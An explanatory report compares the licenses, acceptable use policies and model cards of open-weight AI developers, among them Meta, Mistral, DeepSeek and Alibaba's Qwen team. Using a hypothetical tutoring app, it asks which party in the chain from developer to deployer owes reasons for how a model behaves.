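# Open-weight AI developers' acceptable use policies and who must justify how the models behave

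## What is an acceptable use policy, and how does it differ from rules for the model?

An acceptable use policy (AUP) lists what people may not do with a developer's AI model, such as commit fraud, harass others, or create malware or child sexual abuse material. Companies that sell access to a chatbot publish these policies, and so do many companies that give their models away. Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team in China all publish language models that anyone can download, under various licenses. These policies and licenses mostly cover what people do. Rules for how the model should behave belong in a separate document, which the developer may not have written. Such rules cover what the model refuses, how it answers someone in distress, and how it handles political questions.

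### What releasing the weights means

A language model produces text by running its input through a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets these numbers through training, in which a program adjusts them repeatedly to improve the output. The weights determine most of what a model can do and how it does it. A developer can keep them on its own machines and sell access, as OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT, or publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, whether or not its training data and code are public.

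Muse Spark Open is a recent example. The developer, Meta, trained it and released the weights on October 15, 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and describes it running on a high-end Apple desktop computer. According to Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026), Meta also put the model through extra safety post-training, a late stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model responds. Training produces the model's default behavior, which is what it does when nobody downstream has changed or instructed it.

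The next party is the fine-tuner, anyone who trains the released weights further. Suppose a small firm wants a patient chemistry tutor and has several thousand transcripts of good lessons. It can use existing tools. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announces support for supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and for reinforcement learning, where it learns from scores on its own answers. Either method changes the model's behavior and may affect behavior the firm hadn't considered, including what the model learned from Meta's safety training.

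A host runs the model on its own machines and sells access to it. Meta offers the weights through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and through Hugging Face, a public repository of models. A customer can also run the model on its own machines. The deployer is the organization that offers people the model in a product, in this example an imaginary tutoring company with a homework app. The company writes standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The user is a sixteen-year-old with a chemistry assignment.

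One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI is developer, host and deployer when it runs ChatGPT. Companies also use these terms differently. OpenAI, for example, uses "developer" for a customer who builds an application on its models, whom this report calls a deployer.

### Four documents that may come with a model

A license is the legal permission to copy, run and change the files, along with any conditions the developer sets. Some developers choose a standard permissive license, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allows almost any use, change and redistribution. Meta wrote its own license for Llama, its earlier family of open-weight models. Some licenses have behavioral use clauses, which forbid particular uses. The best-known of these are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), and the research coalition BigScience released its BLOOM model under one.

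A developer's acceptable use policy (AUP) lists the forbidden uses of its model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collects the policies of 30 developers and gives the fullest account of them. ("Foundation model" is a common name for a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.) Employers, schools, websites and public libraries have long had AUPs. Klyman considers the rules for library 3D printers among the most similar to those for foundation models, since a 3D printer can also make nearly anything. Some libraries forbid patrons to print untraceable guns or swastikas. These rules cover what the machine produces, whereas AUPs for most older technologies cover what a person puts in.

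An AUP on its own is only a notice. Klyman explains that developers make it binding by writing it into a contract, either the terms of service for an online product or the license for the model. Meta's Llama 3.2 license, for example, requires licensees to follow a separate AUP, which is "incorporated by reference" into the agreement, so anyone who accepts the license also accepts the AUP.

A model card is a page that a developer publishes with a model to describe it, including its intended uses and the uses the developer considers out of scope. Klyman points out that model cards are not enforceable contracts and that licenses generally do not refer to them. A model card can refer to the license, though. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, reproduces a line from the Llama 4 model card that puts out of scope whatever the AUP and the license prohibit. The license makes those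 prohibitions binding.

The remaining document is the model behavior policy, which sets out how the model itself should act. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which it describes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* as "our public description of how we want our models to behave". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a constitution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, characterizes OpenAI's text as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to describe character and virtue.

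Few models come with all four. Klyman also mentions custom contracts between developers and the firms that distribute their models. These contracts often restrict use too, and it is unclear how much they change the published AUP.

Of the four documents, the AUP is most visibly passed on with the weights. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* has licensees agree that they "will not use, or allow others to use" the model for the listed purposes, so a deployer also makes a promise about its own users. Fine-tuners pass the promise on. The *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* explains that it follows Meta's policy because Bode was made by fine-tuning Llama 2, and its prohibited uses open with Meta's wording, with "Bode" in place of "Llama". Hosts also refer customers to these policies. Databricks' *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* links to each developer's license and use policy, and leaves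 it to Databricks' customers to comply with them.

### Rules for users and rules for the model

Klyman distinguishes acceptable use policies, which apply to users' behavior, from model behavior policies, which apply to the model's behavior. OpenAI publishes both for the products it runs itself, so we can compare a sentence from each on the same subject.

The subject is self-harm. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since November 20, list among the things customers cannot use its services for "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation". In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". (OpenAI has revised the document since then. The October 2026 text calls the model GPT and no longer "the assistant", as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*,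 reports.)

The usage policy sets rules for customers, and OpenAI can cut off those who break them. The Spec sets rules for the model, and so in effect for the people at OpenAI who train it. If the model encourages someone to self-harm, that person has not necessarily broken any rule, but OpenAI has trained a model that fell short of OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI acknowledges in the same edition of the Spec that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

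An example in the Spec shows the difference. A user writes that they have lost their job and cannot pay the rent, and asks where to buy a rope. In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the model offers sympathy and then suggests hardware stores and online shops. In the compliant reply, it responds to the distress, does not answer the shopping question, and urges the user to contact a crisis line. On any ordinary reading, the user has not promoted or facilitated anything, so the usage policy does not apply and only the model's reply can be at fault.

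By contrast, OpenAI notes in the 2025 Spec that spamming and scamming, which its usage policies prohibit, are hard to address through the model's behavior because they depend on how people use the text afterwards. A sales email is the same text whether it goes to one customer or a million strangers, so only a rule for people can separate the two uses. Behavior policies also cover much that no AUP does. Klyman notes, for example, that many developers train their models to be polite but do not prohibit users from generating rude text.

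In practice the distinction is less clear, because developers use the AUP, which is written for users, to build the model's behavior policy. Klyman describes a behavior policy as one way of embedding an AUP in a model. A developer can do this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of the model's answers steer its training, or with a classifier, a separate program that screens the output. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 names self-harm and eating disorders among the risks that this training was meant to reduce, and Klyman finds that the report's list of risks corresponds to the AUP in the Llama 2 license. Anthropic tested whether Claude 3 refused harmless requests because it wrongly classed them as breaches of the AUP.

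An acceptable use policy gives little guidance for training a model. A ban on promoting self-harm identifies a topic that needs care, but it does not specify whether the model should refuse, console the user, name a hotline or keep the conversation going. OpenAI needed several paragraphs and a string of worked examples to specify this for its own models. With open-weight models, later training can also change the behavior. Any decisions Meta made about such conversations are stored in the weights, and a firm that fine-tunes the model on chemistry transcripts can overwrite them without noticing, while the policy that came with the weights stays the same.

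### Open weights and open source

People often call open-weight models "open source". The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of the term, objects to this for two reasons.

One objection is that such terms keep a license from being open source. In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, about Llama 2, the Open Source Initiative cites points 5 and 6 of its definition, which bar a license from discriminating against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavor (kinds of activity). A license that forbids weapons work discriminates against a field of endeavor, whatever the reason for the ban. A license can also discriminate against a group. Klyman, in an earlier post also titled *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, notes that Alibaba Cloud's license for its Qwen-VL model restricted companies with more than 100 million users. When Meta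 released Llama 3 under similar terms, the Open Source Initiative repeated its objection in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* and added that the license fails "freedom 0", the freedom to use the model for any purpose.

The open source definition doesn't let a license restrict what people use the software for, even when the purpose is harmful. The point of open source is that nobody has to ask the rights holder for permission, and a behavioral use clause lets the rights holder decide again what people may do. One can reasonably think that a ban on building weapons matters more than the open source label, and many developers evidently do. But their licenses are then not open source, and the Open Source Initiative is right to want a different word for them.

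The other complaint is about what the developer releases. In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James divides a model into training data, weights and code. An open-weight release includes only the weights, while the organization's definition of Open Source AI also requires the training code and either the data or a detailed description of it. A model under Apache 2.0 can therefore have acceptable license terms and still not qualify as open source, because the developer hasn't released the other required parts. Steen-James gives the example of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2. Because Ai2 had released everything, researchers could insert new facts into the training data and track how the model memorized and forgot them, which is impossible with the weights alone.

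The loose use of "open source" is partly commercial, since programmers think well of the phrase, and the Open Source Initiative accuses Meta of falsely promoting Llama as open source. But some of it is honest confusion. The definition was written for software, and the Open Source Initiative's own post on Llama 2 left open whether the term can apply to a language model at all, since a model consists of several different kinds of resources. The distinction may also seem academic to someone who has just downloaded a model for free and run it. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open uses "open-weight" instead.

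### Who owes reasons, and can terms of use supply them?

Suppose that one evening the sixteen-year-old stops asking about chemistry, sends something close to the message about the rope, and gets a list of shops. The parents want to know why the app answered like that. Four parties contributed to the reply, and each can blame another. Meta trained the model's default behavior. The fine-tuner modified that behavior by training on lesson transcripts. The host could have screened the output and perhaps did not. The tutoring company instructed the model to stick to practical questions and answer them briefly.

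Public authorities in many countries have a legal duty to explain their rules and decisions to the people they affect. These companies are not public authorities, so somebody has to show why one of them would owe the parents a similar explanation, and which one. Steen-James observes that nobody can fully inspect why a model gives a certain output without the code and the training data, so the company closest to the family may be the least able to explain what happened.

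Each company could produce a license or terms of service that forbids promoting self-harm, and might use it to establish whether anyone along the chain broke its terms. But the parents asked why the model treats a message like that one as a question about shopping, and whether anyone had a good reason for allowing that.

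## What do the terms of Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen say?

If the parents asked the tutoring company for the rules behind its app, the company would probably start with any terms that came with the weights. Those terms vary by developer, model and release date. Meta attached a long list of forbidden uses to Llama 4 in April 2025, but sixteen months later it released another model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, which has no such list. DeepSeek dropped its list in early 2025. Mistral's list applies to customers of its own services and exempts its open models. Alibaba's list also covers open models, even though it released the Qwen3 family under plain Apache 2.0.

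### The five groups of prohibitions in the Llama 4 policy

Meta sorts the prohibitions in its Llama 4 policy into five numbered groups. The longest covers breaking the law and violating other people's rights. It prohibits crimes such as terrorism, human trafficking and the exploitation of children, as well as harassment, discrimination in jobs, credit and housing, practicing law or medicine without a license, mishandling private information and writing malware. It also covers failures to act, such as not reporting child sexual abuse material or not checking ages where the law requires it. Most of this conduct is already illegal, so the list mainly gives Meta its own contractual grounds to object.

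The next group of prohibitions covers activities that risk death or bodily harm, and Meta's go well beyond what the law forbids. Meta rules out military and nuclear uses, guns, and the operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies or heavy machinery. Its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electric company that manages the grid for the City of Burlington. The company cannot use Llama to help run the grid, whatever official certification it holds, but it can use Llama for work unrelated to grid operations.

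Meta also includes self-harm in this group, naming suicide, cutting and eating disorders. Read alone, the item would prohibit a crisis service from using Llama to draft replies to suicidal callers, because that use is related to suicide. But the service is allowed because the group's opening words only prohibit engaging in, promoting, inciting, facilitating or helping plan the dangerous activity. The tutoring company probably complies as well. Nobody there promoted suicide, though it is debatable whether an instruction to stick to practical questions facilitated it.

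Meta's rules on intentional deception cover fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation, fake reviews and passing off the model's output as human. Meta's FAQ defines disinformation as false or inaccurate information that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive". This definition is broader than the heading above the rules, which mentions only intentional deception. Under the definition, a student who repeats a wrong date from the model in good faith might be breaking the rules.

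The remaining two groups are one sentence each. One requires licensees to tell end users about known dangers. The other forbids using Llama 4 with outside tools designed to produce unlawful content, or presenting the output of such tools as Meta's.

Meta considers exceptions to its list of prohibited uses case by case. Researchers, universities, government agencies and their partners can email Meta to describe a prohibited use they want it to consider.

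The policy ends with a paragraph about location rather than use. Meta grants no rights in the multimodal Llama 4 models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or to companies with their principal place of business there. People in the EU can still use a product that somebody else has built on them. According to Meta's FAQ, an EU resident who works directly for an American company may run the model for that job but not for private purposes.

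Meta added much of this after Llama 3. The *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* has only four groups of prohibited uses, and it lacks the ban on removing safety measures, the sentence about outside tools and the EU exclusion. Its military clause mentions American export controls but not the laws on biological and chemical weapons, which Meta added later. The EU exclusion began with Llama 3.2, dated September 25, 2024 in the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024). Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4.

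Over the same period Meta relaxed its rule on using Llama models' output to train other AI models. The licenses for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred this, but since Llama 3.1 Meta has allowed it on condition that the new model's name begins with "Llama".

Each policy applies only to its own model, so a company still running Llama 3 is subject to the shorter list. But Meta gives a web address for "the most recent copy" of each policy, so it could revise the text after people have downloaded the weights.

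### The clauses nearest to the model's behavior

Under clause 1h of the Llama 4 policy, licensees must not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures" or switch on functions that Meta has turned off. This clause comes closest to protecting a behavior of the model. For example, if Meta trained Llama 4 to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, someone who deliberately fine-tuned that refusal away would break clause 1h, even if nobody ever asked the altered model about nerve agents.

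The clause is hard to reconcile with the license, which lets people modify the model and create derivative works. Nearly all fine-tuning changes a model's behavior, and the policy does not define a safety measure. For example, a hospital might retrain a model that refuses too many questions about drug doses. Meta could regard those refusals as a safety measure even if the hospital considers them a defect, and the policy provides no basis for resolving the disagreement.

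The clause also covers only what is done "intentionally", so a firm that overwrites Meta's safety training by accident, as the tutoring app's fine-tuner may have done, probably hasn't breached it. A model can therefore lose a behavior without anyone breaching the policy. The clause protects Meta's safety measures but doesn't describe them, so the parents couldn't learn from it how Llama 4 treats a message about a rope.

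Clause 3e, in the group on deception, forbids "representing that the use of Llama 4 or outputs are human-generated". A tutoring company would break it by presenting its app as a teacher called Anna, with a photograph. A company that says nothing on the matter would not break it, because the clause forbids false claims but does not require a notice that the app uses AI.

A model behavior policy would cover another case, in which a student asks the model whether it is a person. If the company has instructed the model to answer yes, the company is making the false claim. If the model answers yes without that instruction, it is unclear whether anyone has represented anything, and clause 3e doesn't specify what answer people should train the model to give.

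The fourth group is a single clause, under which licensees must not "fail to appropriately disclose to end users any known dangers of your AI system". The parents could perhaps use this clause, since it is the only place where Meta requires a company to give information to the people who use its product. The words "your AI system" put the duty on whoever built the system, here the tutoring company, not Meta.

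However, this duty only requires a company to warn users, which it can do without giving reasons for the model's behavior. A line in the app saying that the tutor sometimes responds badly to students in distress would seem to satisfy it. The duty also covers only known dangers, so a company that never tested its app on messages from distressed students has less to disclose than one that did.

### What the Llama 4 license adds

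Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (effective April 5, 2025) makes the use policy part of the contract. It also requires anyone who distributes Llama 4, a derivative of it, or a product or service containing it to provide a copy of the agreement and prominently display the words "Built with Llama". Meta explains in its FAQ that putting the words in the opening sentences of an "about" page is prominent enough, but putting them in a footnote on the last page of a four-page article is not.

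If the tutoring company had used Llama 4, the parents could have found out which developer's model the product was built on, but not what had been done to the model afterwards. Meta requires anyone who fine-tunes Llama to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name and include a short attribution notice, but does not require them to say what they changed.

The license also requires licensees to be old enough to give legal consent, so in many places a sixteen-year-old cannot agree to it. The use policy is addressed to anyone who accesses or uses Llama 4, but in practice the obligation falls on the company.

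A company must ask Meta for a separate license to use Llama 4 if its products and those of its affiliates together had more than 700 million monthly active users when Meta released it. Meta can refuse. A company that passes the limit later does not need the separate license.

Most of the rest of the license allocates risk. Meta provides the model "as is", and licensees are "solely responsible" for deciding whether it is appropriate to use or redistribute it. They also indemnify Meta, which means they cover it against other people's claims over their use or distribution of the model. If the parents sued Meta because Llama 4 had answered their child with a list of shops, the tutoring company would bear the cost under section 5(c). The text makes no exception for replies that came directly from Meta's training.

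Meta lists the disclaimer of warranty, the limit on liability and the choice of California law as the sections that survive when the agreement ends. Oddly, it leaves out Section 5, which contains the indemnity.

These terms are quite specific about who is liable when a model gives a bad answer. They don't specify how the model should have answered, so a company could comply with all of them without ever considering that question.

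### Mistral's weights and its hosted services

Mistral releases some models under permissive licenses and others under restricted ones. Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, has a permissive license. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* lists the model under Apache 2.0 and dates it to December 2025. rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds*, a guide written partly for users in Iran, lists the same license for Small 4 and the three Ministral 3 models.

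Apache 2.0 has no list of forbidden uses. People who redistribute the model must include the license, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed, and they lose the patent rights it grants if they bring certain patent suits. The marking requirement applies to fine-tuners who publish their altered weights, but they need only say that they changed the files. A company that runs the model on its own servers and distributes nothing does not have to mark its changes.

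Mistral has used several restricted licenses. In May 2024 it introduced a Non-Production License, starting with its programming model Codestral. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026), a survey of eight vendors' terms, quotes the central rule, which bars people from supplying the models or their derivatives "in the course of a commercial activity". The models' output does not count as a derivative.

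Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024 under a stricter research license. Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, noted at the time that the license allowed research and non-commercial use, and that businesses could use the model through Mistral's paid service. The model's documentation page, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0* (2024), now marks it as retired and directs users to Large 3, which is licensed under Apache 2.0. But according to rgb.ir, Mistral no longer publishes weights for Codestral.

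Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) grants permission to use the model "without restriction", except that a person has no rights under the license if their company or employer had worldwide revenue of more than $20 million in the preceding month. Such a company can buy a commercial license or use Mistral's hosted service. The limit also applies to derivatives, including those that third parties make. Because it depends on the preceding month's revenue, a growing company could lose its license from one month to the next. rgb.ir lists Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT license.

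The modified MIT license restricts who can use the model, based on revenue, but not what they use it for. A ten-person firm could use the model to write phishing emails without breaching the license, though it would be breaking the law. A large hospital group would need an arrangement with Mistral before using it to summarize discharge notes. Restrictions like these protect Mistral's sales, which is ordinary for a license, but people who hear that a model has a "restricted license" may well assume that the restriction concerns safety.

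Mistral AI sets out its rules about harm in a separate document, the *Usage Policy* (2025), which took effect on November 28, 2025. The policy applies to products on Mistral's own platform, including the chatbot Le Chat. It prohibits illegal activity, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, hatred, threats, fraud, misinformation, invasion of privacy and professional advice from unqualified people. It specifically prohibits denying the Holocaust or other genocides.

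Mistral's entry on self-harm is more specific than Meta's. Users must not generate content that encourages self-harm or gives instructions for it, and Mistral lists "detailed descriptions of self-harm methods" as an example. This comes fairly close to describing what the model should not write. But Mistral addresses the rule to users, who risk losing their accounts, and does not commit to training its models to refuse. In its statement of principles, which also focuses on users, Mistral says it wants technology to be "as neutral as possible" and trusts people to choose the controls that suit them.

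Mistral's policy covers only its own platform. It does not apply to products running on a customer's or partner's machines, or to what Mistral calls its open-source models. For example, the policy covers someone who asks about self-harm in Le Chat, but not someone who asks Large 3 the same question through a tutoring company's server. There, the usage rules would be the tutoring company's own, if it has any.

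### DeepSeek's move to the MIT license

DeepSeek released its early models under its own license, patterned on the Responsible AI Licenses. In the preamble, DeepSeek presented the license as a balance between openness and responsibility. An attachment prohibited uses including military use, the exploitation of minors, false information meant to harm others, and fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights. Anyone who passed the model on had to impose the same restrictions. Unusually, the license also described its terms as informed by the model card.

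When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, it put the code under the MIT license and the weights under its own license with the attachment. A month later it released R1, its reasoning model, with both code and weights under MIT, and an updated V3 followed on the same terms in March 2025. The MIT license requires almost nothing beyond keeping the copyright and permission notices with any copy. The older terms still apply to copies of the original V3, so two companies running DeepSeek models from the same winter may have agreed to quite different terms.

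DeepSeek still uses the MIT license. Its documentation for V4, released on April 24, 2026, includes a table with a row headed "Acceptable Use Policy" (DeepSeek, 2026). The row refers customers of DeepSeek's own service to the terms of service of its Open Platform, and people who download the weights to the MIT license, which does not prohibit any use.

According to the V4 documentation, the model is intended for everyday question answering and "general agent tasks", in which it carries out a series of steps by itself. The documentation also describes a late stage of training on question-and-answer pairs that DeepSeek's researchers produce, a small portion of which may be based on what users have typed. These pairs strongly influence how V4 responds to people, including people in distress. DeepSeek explains how it removes personal details from the pairs but doesn't describe what it wants the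 answers to be like.

### Qwen's license and Alibaba's Usage Policy

The Qwen models show the difference between a license and a use policy most clearly, because Alibaba has both and they do not match. Its early license restricted large companies, and there was no separate use policy. Klyman's April 2024 survey listed a model under the Tongyi Qianwen (Qwen's Chinese name) license among those without an acceptable use policy.

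The larger models kept a license of this kind for some time. According to IntuitionLabs, the license for Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, requires a company to request permission once its product has more than 100 million monthly users. Unlike Meta's limit, this one continues to apply as the company grows. Developers who use the model to build and distribute another model must also credit Qwen. With Qwen3, released in April 2025, Alibaba switched the whole family to Apache 2.0 and added no conditions.

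Alibaba's undated *Usage Policy* applies to all users of its AI products and services, and expressly includes "open-source models". It does not name Qwen, but Alibaba's *Model Governance*, a page on the group's corporate website, repeats much of the wording under the heading "Prohibited Uses of Qwen".

Alibaba's policy is in some ways stricter than Meta's. Besides the usual crimes, it forbids sexually explicit content, depictions of extreme gore, conspiracy theories, and inferring people's emotions at work or in school unless the law permits it. An ordinary horror novel could violate the policy. Users must be adults or have a parent's consent. The policy also prohibits ghostwriting and cheating in education, so a homework app built on Qwen would need to limit how much of the homework it did.

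Alibaba requires a qualified person to review output on medical, legal and financial matters before anyone acts on it or passes it on. This requirement restricts how people use the output, but not what the model can produce. Alibaba also prohibits "jailbreaking", or getting around a model's safeguards, and gives reverse engineering, malicious prompts and scraping as examples. It doesn't list retraining a downloaded model, although the general wording about bypassing safeguards might cover it.

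Alibaba also writes in the policy that it continuously improves safety by training its models "to refuse harmful instructions". This is the only statement in the four developers' use policies about what a model should do. It does not specify which instructions are harmful or what the model should do other than refuse, and Alibaba presents it as a description of its work rather than a commitment to users.

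On its governance page, Alibaba describes responsibility for Qwen as "always resting with the people and organizations who deploy it". "Always" is a strong word from a company that chose the training data and decided which requests the model should refuse. The same page mistakenly names "the Qwen model" as the party that investigates breaches and takes legal action, where Alibaba presumably means itself.

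Apache 2.0 lets a company use Qwen3 for any purpose, but under the Usage Policy, which is on a different website, the company agrees to a long list of exceptions just by using the model. It is doubtful whether such a policy binds someone who accepted only the license, and the tutoring company could reasonably have used Qwen3 without knowing that the policy existed.

### What changed in 2026

Meta made the year's sharpest change in terms on August 10, 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a good home computer, under Apache 2.0. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) celebrated the model as open source in its title. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes a more careful judgment from Amanda Brock, the head of the British organization OpenUK, who called the terms "markedly different from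 Llama" and free of commercial restrictions but noted that releasing only the weights is not fully open source.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) still links to a separate Usage Policy in the same repository, even though it states that everything in the release is under Apache 2.0. Under out-of-scope uses, the card rules out breaking the law and using the model in any way that the Apache 2.0 license prohibits. The second restriction adds very little, since Apache 2.0 prohibits no particular use. Similar wording on the Llama 4 card referred to a substantive acceptable use policy, and Meta seems to have kept the wording but changed the reference to the Apache license.

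The Muse Glimmer card covers the model's behavior in more detail than the license does. Meta describes training the model on examples of correct safety behavior, then using reinforcement learning to penalize "policy violations" and reward helpful answers to legitimate requests. It tested whether the model refuses harmful requests, responds sensibly to borderline ones and asks for confirmation before taking an irreversible action. This outlines a model behavior policy, but the card does not include the policies that Meta trained the model to follow, so readers cannot tell what counts as a violation.

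The card also addresses use by children, a situation close to the tutoring company's. Meta does not intend people under 18 to download or use Muse Glimmer. If a product might still reach them, Meta makes deployers responsible for assessing and reducing the risks. It recommends adding safeguards around the model in any case, and *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's page for compressed copies of the model, repeats that recommendation. The advice is sensible, and the parents might reasonably ask whether the company followed it. But the advice is in a model card, and the license the company accepted contains no such duty.

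Two months later, Meta went back to writing its own terms, releasing the far larger Muse Spark Open on October 15 under a new Muse Model License. Meta described the license as having "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free", implying that some developers need another arrangement. Meta did not mention forbidden uses in the announcement, but said it gave the model additional safety training because open weights carry considerations of their own.

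Other developers have also added conditions based on business size. IntuitionLabs' September 2026 survey covers Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A company that sells access to AI models as a service needs a separate agreement with Moonshot to use K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have earned more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot exempts internal use. For the earlier Kimi K2, Moonshot had asked large companies only to display the model's name. The new condition is aimed at companies that could otherwise sell access to K3 in competition with Moonshot, which paid to train it.

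Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had moved toward fewer conditions. It once required commercial users of its GLM-4-9B-Chat model to register, but later released GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 under the MIT license. A distributor can add its own terms to an MIT-licensed model. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3 Flash*, a catalog entry for one of Z.ai's newer models, lists the MIT license as additional information and puts downloads from the catalog under an NVIDIA agreement. A deployer's obligations therefore depend on where it got the files as well as who trained the model.

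According to IntuitionLabs, Tencent's license for its Hunyuan-A13B model still includes a use policy, which prohibits high-stakes automated decisions about individuals in areas such as medicine, education and policing. Tencent also withholds the license from the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The newer conditions from Mistral and Moonshot, however, mostly concern how much money a company makes and whether it competes with the developer. A deployer could use them to work out whether it owes a payment, but they don't help anyone understand an answer the model gave.

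The table lists the four developers' main terms. In the last column, a clause counts only if it addresses how the model should act, not just what people may do with it.

| Model or service | Terms | Whom they bind | To what | Any clause on the model's behavior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 (April 2025) | Community license with acceptable use policy | Licensees, including fine-tuners, hosts and deployers | Five groups of prohibitions; copy of the agreement and "Built with Llama"; indemnity; separate license for the largest companies | No direct rule; clause 1h bars the intentional removal of safety measures |
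| Meta, Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Apache 2.0, with a separate Usage Policy linked from the model card | Under the license, mainly people who redistribute the model | Including the license, keeping notices, marking changed files | None in the license; the model card outlines the safety training |
| Meta, Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Muse Model License | People who use the weights | "Limited commercial terms" | Meta's announcement mentions none |
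| Mistral, Large 3 (December 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Mainly people who redistribute the model | Including the license, keeping notices, marking changed files | None |
| Mistral, modified MIT license (2025) | MIT with a revenue limit | Everyone who uses the weights | Keeping notices; no rights above $20 million in monthly revenue | None |
| Mistral, hosted services (November 2025) | Usage Policy | Users of Mistral's own platform | Prohibited content and activities | None; the rules on content address users |
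| DeepSeek, V4 weights (April 2026) | MIT | People who copy or redistribute the model | Keeping the copyright and permission notices | None |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 (April 2025) | Apache 2.0, with a separate Usage Policy | Under the license, mainly people who redistribute the model; Alibaba addresses the policy to all users | Notices under the license; prohibited uses and human review under the policy | None in the license; in the policy, a remark that Alibaba trains its models to refuse harmful instructions |

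## How common are use restrictions, and do developers explain them?

Most popular open-weight models have no acceptable use policy, or at least none that their model cards mention. Developers that publish a policy differ widely in what they forbid. Some have explained their choices, but deployers mostly have to look for the explanations in blog posts, press statements and research papers, because the policies themselves are largely lists of prohibited uses.

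### The 500 most-downloaded models

The most recent count comes from Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*. They checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026, for a license, an acceptable use policy (AUP) and safety-related words. Nearly all the models had a model card, and 425 stated a license, but only 106 (21.2%) had an AUP. Permissive licenses, mostly Apache 2.0 or MIT, covered 307 models (61.4%).

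Of the 106 models with an AUP, 89 had one in a custom license, such as Meta's Llama license or one of the RAIL licenses. The other 17 were from Google's Gemma family, which has a separate policy on prohibited uses.

These figures depend heavily on whether the Qwen Usage Policy is counted. Alibaba's models made up 96 of the 500, and Chae and colleagues excluded the policy because neither the model cards nor the licenses refer to it. Including it would raise the total to 202 models, or about 40%. The lower figure better reflects what a deployer would learn from the download page, while the higher one is closer to the share of models whose developer has published a list of forbidden uses somewhere.

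The study counts models, so a developer with many popular sizes and versions is counted many times. Alibaba could therefore have nearly doubled the headline figure by adding one line to its model cards. Downloads are also a rough measure of use, since a host can download a model once and serve it to millions of people.

Chae and colleagues found that a model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words its model card contained. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google had many such words, and Qwen's had few.

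The word counts are a weak measure, though. The list for chemical, biological and nuclear risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that only describes a model's general capabilities would count as addressing weapons of mass destruction. The study's criticism of the cards' content is more informative. According to the study, many cards state that a model may generate harmful content but do not describe how the developer tested for this or when the safeguards fail.

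### The 127 prohibited uses

Klyman read the policies of 30 developers line by line and sorted the prohibitions into 127 categories, one for each distinct forbidden use. A policy counted toward a category only if it prohibited the use in nearly the same words. The survey dates from April 2024, before Llama 4, Qwen3 and DeepSeek's move to the MIT license, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

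The 12 developers that had released the weights of their main model prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for the 18 closed developers. The gap is small compared with the variation within each group, but its direction is a little surprising because people often choose open models for the freedom they offer. Among the open developers, Meta and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, each had 44 prohibitions, while the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had six. The closed developers ranged from 12 prohibitions at the search company Perplexity to 69 at Anthropic.

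Klyman offers three possible explanations for the higher average among open developers. Many of them use Responsible AI Licenses, which contain a long standard list of use restrictions. The averages also leave out developers with no policy. Many open developers have none, whereas even small closed companies tend to have one. Open developers also often can't enforce their policies against individual users, so a longer list "may come at less cost".

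The last and least flattering explanation is that developers may not expect to enforce their bans. A developer that enforces a ban loses some customers and has to settle borderline cases, so it has a reason to consider whether it really wants the ban. A developer that never expects to enforce a ban can add it with almost no consequences for itself.

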